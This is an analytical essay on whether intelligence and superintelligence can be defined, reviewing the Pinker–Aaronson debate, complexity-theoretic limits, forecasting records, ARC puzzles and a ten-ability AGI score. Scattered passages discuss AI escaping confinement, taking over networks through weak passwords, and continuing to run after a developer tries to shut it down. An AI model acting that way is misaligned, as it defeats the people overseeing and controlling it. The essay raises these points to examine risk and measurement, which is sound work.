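Pinker finds most descriptions of artificial general intelligence either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" undefined. The mystical ones assume a power to solve any problem.

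Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects engineers to build "better and better gadgets" but never a superintelligence.

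Legg and Hutter started from almost the same definition, but they averaged an agent's performance over all environments, which Pinker sees no reason to do. Andrew Gauthier, a reader of Aaronson's blog, replied that Pinker had confused a strategy with the system that produces it. One basketball player can learn both sets of rules, and can also drive a car and empty a dishwasher. This is a good objection, because Pinker's definition doesn't settle in advance how far a system's abilities extend. Anyone can find out by trying the system on different tasks.

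The writer Kevin Kelly had made a similar case in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He doubted that anyone could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, since a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns. He predicted that machines would surpass humans in many kinds of thinking but that no single machine would do everything better, a prediction people can check whatever "intelligence" means.

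The blogger Scott Alexander, who also took part in the 2022 debate, thinks the animals can be ranked. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) cites studies that found a general factor of mental ability in rats and primates, like the one in humans. He adds that the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. If so, "intelligence" is a useful word for machines for the same reason it is for people.

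Pinker accepts the general factor in humans but thinks it has no bearing on AI. *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), a sequel published that July, includes his comparison of the general factor to a magazine's overall ratings of cars. A car with a better engine often has a better sound system too, so each car can be given a single score, but nobody could use the scores to design a "supervehicle". Pinker also points out that programs of the 1970s could already beat people at parts of an IQ test, such as remembering strings of digits. Correlations among abilities make it reasonable to rank systems, but they don't show what a system above the top of the ranking would be like.

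### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson freely admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence. Instead he gave an example:

1. If thinking is a kind of computation, a computer could in principle simulate Albert Einstein's brain, neuron by neuron.
2. A faster computer could run the same simulation a thousand times as fast.
3. Given what physicists knew in 1904, the simulated Einstein would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later.
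4. Add simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others at the same speed, with thousands of copies, and they would soon be the leading intellectual force on earth.

The timing is roughly right, because the real Einstein took ten years to get from special to general relativity, and a thousandth of ten years is under four days. Aaronson only wants one example that nearly everybody would call superintelligent, and he doesn't expect anyone to build AI by copying brains. If there is such an example, he says, the remaining question is "merely" one of engineering. He allows that all progress up to 2022 might have covered only 0.00001% of the distance.

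Aaronson's example of a fast Einstein is enough to show that "superintelligence" has a meaning, but it is much less useful as a test. Real AI systems are far better than people at some things and worse at others, and Aaronson gives no way to tell how close such a system is to superintelligence. We can know that a billionaire is rich without drawing a line between rich and poor, but we need that line to tax the rich.

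### Speed, quality and experiments

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein resisted quantum mechanics, and in the early 1950s he said that only a world government could prevent humanity from destroying itself. Pinker doubted that we would call a machine superintelligent for making such pronouncements in seconds. Another reader, Mateus Araújo, thought this unfair because coming up with relativity in a couple of hours would be impressive enough. But Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, so a fast Einstein who gave poor political advice would not qualify.

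Pinker also argued that speed helps little in a search that grows exponentially. Suppose a scientist has to find the one correct theory among 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. Checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. A thousandfold speed-up would reduce this to 40 billion years, still about three times the age of the universe. Scientists succeed because they look in the right places, and Pinker attributes this to the quality of their thinking.

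Aaronson rightly called this a "switcheroo", since his simulated Einstein already has the real one's talent for looking in the right places and only then gets faster. The computer scientist Ernest Davis illustrated the limits of speed with a mediocre physicist of 1910 who, sped up a thousandfold, would presumably write thousands of mediocre papers. Davis also doubted that a fast Einstein would have produced much more after relativity. Aaronson conceded that this was possible but thought it a radical position to take by default.

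Pinker's argument was stronger on experiments, which take time however fast one thinks. If a discovery takes a year of thinking and a year in the laboratory, thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total from two years to one year and nine hours. Kelly calls the belief that thinking alone is enough "thinkism", and gives the example of ageing, which nobody could explain just by reading the existing literature.

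Some discoveries, however, need no new evidence, only someone to work them out. Araújo argued that physicists had everything they needed for special relativity by 1862, so a fast enough mind could have found it 43 years earlier. To settle this, Pinker and Aaronson would have to know how much of science is like relativity and how much is like the study of ageing, and neither offered an estimate.

On safety, Pinker complained that people imagine an intelligent tool with an "alpha-male lust for domination". Aaronson answered that an AI would only need a different idea of how the world should be and the power to bring it about. Humans have driven at least 900 animal species to extinction, usually because the animals were in the way or nobody cared enough to protect them. This linking argument depends on the AI's goals and power, and a high score on an intelligence test would not establish either.

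### Recognizing superintelligence and building it

In July, Pinker compared superintelligence to a comic-book hero's superpowers. He argued that we can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision and great strength, and would recognize Superman if we met him. But we almost certainly never will, because people made him up without asking how such a body could work. Pinker granted that we could recognize a superintelligence too, and called it incoherent only "in the sense of being physically realizable".

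Aaronson noticed that this was a large concession. He calls something "coherent" if we could recognize it when we saw it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent in this sense but impossible to build, while a square circle isn't coherent. If superintelligence is like the perpetual motion machine, the two men no longer disagree about definitions, and Pinker needs a reason to think it is physically impossible. Known physical laws rule out perpetual motion, but Pinker named none that rules out a mind better than ours. Aaronson, like the reader who criticized Benthall, pointed to the tight limits on the human brain's size and energy use.

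Aaronson was more convincing on whether "superintelligence" means anything, but he did not refute Pinker's warnings about extrapolation and experiments. Both men's points are compatible with machines coming to outdo people at most things, though perhaps more slowly than some forecasters expect.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Aaronson expected to know vastly more by the end of the decade. He suggested watching whether language models would learn to reject absurd premises and whether they could produce original mathematical proofs. In a later comment, he said he thought the future would belong more to AI than to us once AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, design new fusion reactors from a vague description, and write thousands of literary masterpieces. He admitted he had no conclusive argument for this.

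The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, says roughly that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as if they had been placed at random. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved it with the company's models. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Others have since verified it independently. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will need years to work out the ideas for themselves.

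It was one of many such results that autumn. In September, an OpenAI model completed a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) says both humans and AI made crucial contributions, and the computing cost at least about $15 million. In October, OpenAI released 372 more results.

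These results are strong evidence against Pinker's doubt in 2022 that larger models would avoid the blunders of smaller ones. One of those blunders was failing to add one trophy to two, a sum Scott Alexander says GPT-4 could already do. The proofs are also relevant to Pinker's point about exponential search, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. No amount of speed would have found this one by trying them all, so the models must have been good at looking in the right places, which is what Pinker meant by quality.

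Nobody needed a definition of intelligence to recognize the achievement, which also favours Aaronson. But mathematics is where Pinker's point about experiments matters least. A computer can check a proof as soon as a model writes it, whereas a fusion reactor or a drug has to be tested in the physical world. Lin (2026), in *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, thinks machines now do mathematics better than anyone who has ever lived, but observes that many experimental scientists feel very differently about superintelligence than mathematicians do.

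Pinker could also say that people chose the goal, so a system that proves a famous conjecture on request is, in his terms, a very good gadget. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges mathematicians to keep deciding which mathematics is worth doing. They can do so only as long as the machines work on what people ask for, and the proof is no evidence about whether the machines will keep doing that.

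In September 2026, Pinker still called most doom scenarios preposterous in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). Three days after the Riemann announcement, he published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a long essay arguing against them. Aaronson has little patience left for sceptics who keep naming a new feat that would impress them. Twenty years ago, he writes, he and his colleagues would have called machines escaping confinement or solving the great mathematical problems a reason to panic, and now both have happened.

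It is fair to hold people to the signs they named in advance, but those signs were only stand-ins. Aaronson chose the Riemann hypothesis because it seemed obvious to him that a machine able to prove it would soon run much else, though he had no knockdown argument for this. In the language of test theory, the test is passed, but its validity, meaning whether passing it shows that the machine will soon run much else, is still open.

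Scott Alexander argues more simply that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will surpass humans. He says he needs nothing more philosophical than this. His argument requires only a ranking of intelligence, not a scale with equal steps, and the record since 2022 supports it. But it doesn't establish when this will happen, and people could lose control of a system before it surpassed them or keep control of one afterwards.

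### Hardness in place of intelligence

In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Pebblebed, 2025), Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues for discussing hardness instead of intelligence. He says computer scientists have no concept of intelligence that they can use to prove theorems, calculate limits or test a system. Legg and Hutter's definition is a counterexample, since it supports theorems and a rough test, but Adams is right that few people in the debate use it.

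They do have a precise concept of hardness. One example of a hard problem is finding values for 100 yes-or-no variables that meet a list of conditions, such as "at least one of A, B and C must be true" and "at least one of B, D and E must be false". Checking a proposed set of values is quick, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, and nobody knows a method that is always fast as the number of variables grows. This problem is NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Planning a delivery route under a given length and packing a bag with the most valuable items are problems of the same kind.

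Adams concludes that hard problems limit every computer, however clever its program, so a superintelligence would be far from godlike. Adams also concludes that engineers could build barriers for AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do when they design codes that an attacker can break only by solving one.

The mathematical limits are real but may not prevent a machine from doing harm. Hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, and particular large cases can be manageable. In 2006, for example, researchers proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points in a chip design problem. A machine could also take over a computer network with an exposed password, without solving an NP-complete problem. Humans face the same limits as machines, and these limits haven't stopped us from harming other animals.

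Much of complexity theory depends on assumptions, although Adams calls it a matter of "settled theorems". The biggest assumption is that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no fast solution. Adams says that all serious researchers believe this but acknowledges that nobody has proved it. P versus NP was still open at the start of December 2026.

AI has already overturned two smaller assumptions. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Known methods took about n² steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They had assumed the same about the exponent of 3 for finding the shortest path between every pair of n places. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in "Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP", using a proof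 that an internal Anthropic model had produced. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995.

In practice this changes almost nothing. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting any overhead. Halving the work would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. So Adams could say that the limit barely moved. But researchers had based many other results on the assumption that it would not move at all, and it took a machine to disprove that assumption.

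Other results from the same months support Adams. One of OpenAI's October proofs established the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that this implies many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP does not equal VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. AI has therefore been strengthening the case for some computational limits and finding ways around others.

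Cryptography is the more worrying case because Adams uses it as his model. He wrote that serious people were mostly not worried about strong AI breaking it. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses their models had found. In their "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography", the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

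The weaknesses don't show that P equals NP. Most codes in use depend on narrower problems, such as factoring large numbers, which nobody has shown to be NP-complete. Someone could therefore break a widely used code without proving that P equals NP. Confining an AI behind such a problem is risky because a sufficiently intelligent AI might be the first to discover that the problem is easy.

### Warnings before thermometers

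Adams says that people who propose extreme measures, such as banning whole branches of research, should first produce a formal theory at least as strict as complexity theory. Few past warnings would have met that standard.

People could warn each other about fire and rank fires by heat long before anyone could measure temperature. Parents had worried about feverish children for thousands of years when Daniel Fahrenheit made the first reliable mercury thermometers in the early eighteenth century. Without a thermometer, people could still tell that a fire that melts lead but not silver is cooler than one that melts both.

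Claims about amounts were less reliable. Mercury boils at about 675°F, so a mercury thermometer couldn't measure the heat of a kiln. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured higher temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank, and extended Fahrenheit's scale to cover them. He put the melting point of silver at about 4,700°F and that of cast iron at nearly 18,000°F. The true figures are about 1,760°F and 2,100°F. Wedgwood was right that cast iron melts at a higher temperature than silver, and his kilns were certainly dangerous, but his numbers were far too high.

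A forecast that AI will become a thousand times more intelligent than people is like Wedgwood's figure for iron, and critics are right to ask how anyone measured it. A warning that AI systems are getting better at breaking into computers is more like the warning about fire. It would be unreasonable to dismiss that warning because nobody has defined intelligence.

The comparison with fire makes the warning seem better supported than it is in one respect, because everybody has been burned but nobody has lived under an uncontrollable superintelligence. People who warn about one have to rely on an argument, so it is fair to ask them how ability would lead to loss of control, even without asking for a definition. Standing back from a fire is also easy. Adams has a point that expensive or oppressive measures need better evidence than cheap ones, though waiting for that evidence would also be risky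 if the disaster were irreversible.

### Priors and forecasts

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends a position between Pinker's and Aaronson's that he calls responsible scepticism. He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever people can. But he doubts that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly become far better than the best humans at almost everything, and transform the world shortly afterwards.

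One of his reasons is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a forecast of the largest and fastest change in human history should start with a low prior probability. How much this matters depends on how low the prior is and on the evidence since. Williams himself reports evidence that sceptics have set their priors too low. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025.

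One miss doesn't prove much about a forecaster, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But someone who had said 50% would have given the result about 22 times the probability, and deserves correspondingly more trust on the next question about AI and mathematics. Williams adds that forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

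Williams concludes that the sceptics' best arguments are about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. Since none of these arguments is decisive, he thinks sceptics must accept that the other side may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. His position seems a better response to the evidence of 2026 than Pinker's, because it keeps the doubts that survived the debate and drops the expectation that AI would stall.

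The olympiad forecast named a competition, a score and a date, so its failure was clear. Forecasters could write similarly specific questions about control, such as whether an AI system will keep running for a week after its developer has tried to shut it down. A good record of forecasting progress in mathematics would be weak evidence that someone's answers to these questions were right, because people could correctly predict machines' abilities and still be wrong about how machines will use them.

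## Two tests built from a definition: ARC and the psychometric AGI score

While Pinker and Aaronson argued over whether superintelligence needs a definition, other researchers defined intelligence and built tests from their definitions. François Chollet, then at Google, defined intelligence as efficiency in learning and made a set of puzzles to measure it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and a large group of colleagues took their definition from human intelligence testing and score AI systems out of 100. Researchers can use both tests on the most advanced models, whereas Legg and Veness's test had ranked only simple programs.

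### Intelligence as efficient learning

If a person plays chess well, we can reasonably infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that this inference fails for machines. Programmers can write the skill into a machine or let it practise on unlimited data, and then its skill tells us little about how it would cope with a new game. He therefore defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Leaving out some details, his formula is:

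intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

- Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the level the system reaches.
- Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that the system could not get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles the practice examples.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system had at the start.
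- Experience is the relevant new information that it received during practice, measured in the same units.

Suppose two systems learn the same board game to the same standard. The generalization difficulty is 0.6 and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 (leaving out value and skill, which are the same for both). The second needs 0.9, so it scores 0.6/1.0, or 0.6. The first is 2.5 times as intelligent on this task, although the two play equally well. If programmers had given a third system the complete solution, its generalization difficulty would be 0, and so would its score.

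Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. But he rejects their ambition to measure every possible mind on one absolute scale. He thinks we can compare two systems only on tasks that both can learn, and recommends human tasks as the standard. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. Chollet does not claim that it does, and offers his definition as useful for research rather than as the only correct one.

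### An ARC puzzle

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. In one of its puzzles, the test-taker sees three pairs of coloured grids. The first grid in each pair contains an incomplete symmetrical pattern, and the second contains the finished one. The test-taker then gets a new incomplete grid and has to draw the finished version without being told the rule. Other puzzles involve finding the shape that appears most often or extending a line that bounces off obstacles.

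The answer has to be right in every square, and the original rules allowed three attempts. With ten colours and about 90 squares in a typical grid, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to fill it in, so guessing is hopeless. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only ideas that Chollet thinks people are more or less born with, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He made 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 of them secret. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle.

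The ARC score is the percentage of puzzles solved, and nobody calculates Chollet's formula for each system. Chollet instead tried to keep priors and experience small and roughly equal for everyone by using unfamiliar puzzles with few examples. This works less well if developers train a system on thousands of similar puzzles they generated. By Chollet's definition, such a system is less intelligent than one that gets the same score without the practice, but the scores don't show the difference. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than a thousandfold.

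### From 3% to 95.8% in eighteen months

ARC now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 is the 2019 test. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its puzzles are harder to solve with sheer computing power, which had helped systems beat the first version. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

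| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best models at launch | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, adapted setup | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup | 70.3% |
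| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted setup | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | 79% |

"ARC-AGI-2" (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reports the o3 score, and "ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports the March 2026 figure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September scores. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) gives the later Astra scores in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" and the Claude score in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka".

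Smaller systems improved quickly too. In the ARC Prize competition, systems have to work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

The standard ARC-AGI-3 setup carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. Switching to the adapted setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score at medium reasoning effort from 38.6% to 98.4%, whereas upgrading Astra to GPT-6.2 raised the best standard score by less than 8 points.

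Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in concluding from this gap that the setup deserves the credit. The setup contains no solutions to the games, and human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But a score belongs to a model and a setup together, so comparing one model's adapted score with another's standard score is misleading. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra.

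### What saturation says about the models and the test

In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to make real progress on ARC. Models can now infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples or, in ARC-AGI-3, by experimenting. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Counting actions comes close to measuring what Chollet meant by efficiency, but it leaves out everything the model learned in training.

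ARC scores alone do not show what else these models can do. Chollet suggested that a system with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He also admitted that "test validity is not established" and that his hopes might prove wrong, as the psychologist Allen Newell's did after he predicted in 1973 that progress in computer chess would bring progress in many other abilities.

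Results from some small programs are a reason for caution about treating ARC scores as a measure of general ability. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and costs about $0.000035 per puzzle. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes a small model that was trained from scratch in an hour and a half and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Both scored higher than o3, which got 3%, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. Yet neither could write software or answer questions about law or medicine, as o3 could.

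Chollet could reply that the test is working as intended, because o3 had a lot of skill but little ability to learn new things on the spot. That is a fair defence of the test as a measure of intelligence as he defines it. It also shows that one system can outrank another on ARC while being much less able to affect the world.

The best competition entries also depend heavily on engineering. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system, built on an openly available model, that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Its agents, for example, test possible rules with short bursts of moves and write the confirmed ones in files. Frieder credits the result to many such choices, not to any single component. The developers had never seen the hidden games, but they knew what kind of games to expect. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a solver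 that produces the right grid in ARC-AGI-1 has learned the rule well enough to use it in closely related tasks.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called the September result impressive but no proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the newer model achieved a perfect score but that users complained about its failures.

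ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No set of puzzles can prove that a system has this ability, but one failure can show that it doesn't. So the foundation makes a new test whenever models master the old one, and treats the tasks that people still find easier as the remaining gap. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it can't measure how far a machine has surpassed people, because a system that barely solves every puzzle and one that solves them all easily both score 100%.

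Counting actions extends the scale only a little. If a person needs 60 actions to win a game and the minimum is 20, a machine can be at most three times as efficient as that person. Showing that a machine learns a thousand times as efficiently as a human would require tasks on which humans waste at least 99.9% of their experience.

### Chollet on the intelligence explosion

In 2017, two years before he published ARC, Chollet argued against an intelligence explosion in his essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". He thought intelligence was always specialized for certain problems, and that a person's capability depended on a body, an upbringing, tools and a civilization's accumulated knowledge as well as a brain. He argued that improving the brain alone would soon make one of the other parts the bottleneck.

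Chollet also argued that science is already a self-improving system. Scientists use their discoveries to make better instruments and computers, which help them discover more. Yet in his view science advances at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of scientists and their spending have grown exponentially. Yudkowsky replied that humans and chimpanzees live in the same world, yet the difference in their brains has made an enormous difference to what they can do.

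In his 2019 paper, Chollet is more open to superhuman machines than the essay's title might suggest. He wrote that human efficiency need not be an upper limit, and that systems that learned more efficiently or could learn a wider range of tasks would be more intelligent than people. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a laboratory that aims to build AGI. He evidently believes AGI is worth pursuing, but this doesn't commit him to an intelligence explosion. One can expect machines to surpass people and still expect experiments, money and computing power to limit how fast they improve.

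ARC scores rose sharply between 2025 and 2026, but human engineers, new training methods and larger budgets contributed to the rise. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from AI systems improving their successors.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists derived from a century of data on human mental tests. The theory puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left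 out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell.

Each of the remaining ten abilities is worth ten points:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
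| Reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
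| Total | | 27 | 57 |

This is one of the more concrete definitions of AGI. Unlike with ARC, someone who disagrees with the total can see exactly where the points came from. The test is also harder to beat by memorizing a fixed set of questions, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task and encourage testers to use new examples. But testers have to use their judgment, so two of them may give the same model different scores.

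GPT-5's score of 57 is something like an examination mark. It does not mean that the model had 57% of an adult's intelligence, or that developers had done 57% of the work. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and say other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total may mislead, since a model could score 90 while remembering nothing from one day to the next.

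Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system could count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also questions the use of a simple average, which lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. How the scores are combined matters a good deal. If storing memories were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would fall from 57 to about 44. Multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root would give both models a score of zero.

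### Whether the abilities add up to a quantity

A more basic objection is that intelligence may not be a quantity. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, takes this objection from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that psychologists had assigned numbers to mental attributes without first checking that the attributes were quantities.

Michell says a quantity must have additive structure as well as an order. Length is additive, since a three-metre rod is as long as a one-metre rod and a two-metre rod laid end to end. Nobody has shown that one person's intelligence equals another's plus some amount.

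Brock applies this to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and has described what would follow from "linearly increasing intelligence". Such claims require a scale of intelligence with equal steps. Brock is right that Altman has not shown that the steps are equal, and the AGI score does not show it either. Its ten points for hearing equal its ten points for mathematics only because Hendrycks and colleagues decided they should.

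But Michell argues that nobody has done the work, so its outcome is still open. Researchers can also look for additive structure without laying anything end to end. In 1964 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that, when a result depends on two factors, such as a person's ability and a question's difficulty, the pattern of rankings can reveal whether the factors behave like quantities. Many warnings about AI also depend only on a ranking, or on no overall measure.

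The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) object even to the ranking. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they expect AI to combine superhuman ability at some tasks with failures that few people would make, which they call "strange intelligence". They accept that a system can be more or less general, in the sense of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. But there are countless goals and environments, and for any way of weighting them, another is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

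They conclude that an absurd mistake does not show that a system lacks great general intelligence, and that excellent results on one kind of test do not show that it has broad abilities. Both conclusions seem right, and they apply to Astra's perfect ARC score as well as to its users' complaints.

Their objection to ranking is weaker for GPT-4 and GPT-5, because GPT-5 scored at least as high on all ten abilities and so cannot rank lower under any weighting. But the size of its lead depends on the weights. If only general knowledge counted, GPT-5 would be an eighth better. If only mathematics counted, it would be two and a half times as good, and if only reasoning counted, the ratio would be infinite because GPT-4 scored zero. So the scores support calling GPT-5 more capable than GPT-4 on this list of abilities, but not twice as intelligent.

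"AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (Goldfeder et al., 2026) questions the human standard. It argues that humans seem general to us because we judge ourselves by tasks that matter to humans. It proposes aiming for systems that can learn to beat people at important tasks and also do useful things that people can't. Chollet agrees that human intelligence is highly specialized, but he uses human tasks as the standard because he thinks they are the only range we can currently assess. His argument seems adequate for comparing machines with people, but it gives no reason to think that a machine's most dangerous abilities will be ones that humans have.

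### The general factor in people and language models

The best reply to these objections is that abilities are not independent. Brock traces this reply to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored high on the rest. Spearman took this as a sign that all intellectual activities share a "fundamental function". Statisticians can estimate a single score, the general factor, that accounts for much of the pattern. If abilities rise and fall together, most reasonable weightings will produce similar rankings, so the choice of weights matters much less.

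Language models show a similar pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2024) examined 591 models on 12 tests in "Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models". Models that did better on one test tended to do better on the others, and a general factor accounted for much of this correlation. Larger models tended to score higher on that factor, with diminishing returns. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this study and another as evidence that models' capabilities are closely related to the computing power used to train them.

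Astral Codex Ten considers a concept useful if the things it covers tend to correlate, and by that standard "intelligence" is meaningful when applied to language models. But we can't infer from these correlations whether an intelligence explosion will happen or how large it would be.

Correlations also depend on which systems we compare. Suppose three language models score 30, 60 and 90 in reading and 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics. The correlation between the two subjects is perfect. If we add a calculator that scores 0 in reading and 100 in mathematics, and a translation program that scores 95 and 0, the correlation becomes −0.44. The general factor in language models may exist mainly because developers train them in similar ways and make them better at everything by making them larger. AI systems built in a different way could lack that general factor.

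Ilić and Gignac were unsure whether their factor reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning the knowledge and skill the models acquired in training. Chollet's definition is based on this distinction, and correlations alone can't show which of the two the factor reflects. Like IQ, the general factor has no true zero, because it only describes how systems differ from one another.

### From either score to loss of control

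Neither test was designed to predict whether people will lose control of an AI system, though some of the abilities they measure would help a system escape control. A machine that can explore an unfamiliar game without instructions may also be good at exploring an unfamiliar computer network. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. ARC-AGI-3 includes what ARC Prize calls goal-setting, but this means working out how to win the game, which a perfectly obedient system might also do well.

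The AGI score has a similar limitation. A score of 100 means a system matches a very well-educated adult, and societies usually manage to control well-educated adults. A machine might be harder to control because it could run thousands of copies of itself, work much faster than people or have access to important computers. Apart from a few simple tests of speed, the score doesn't measure any of these.

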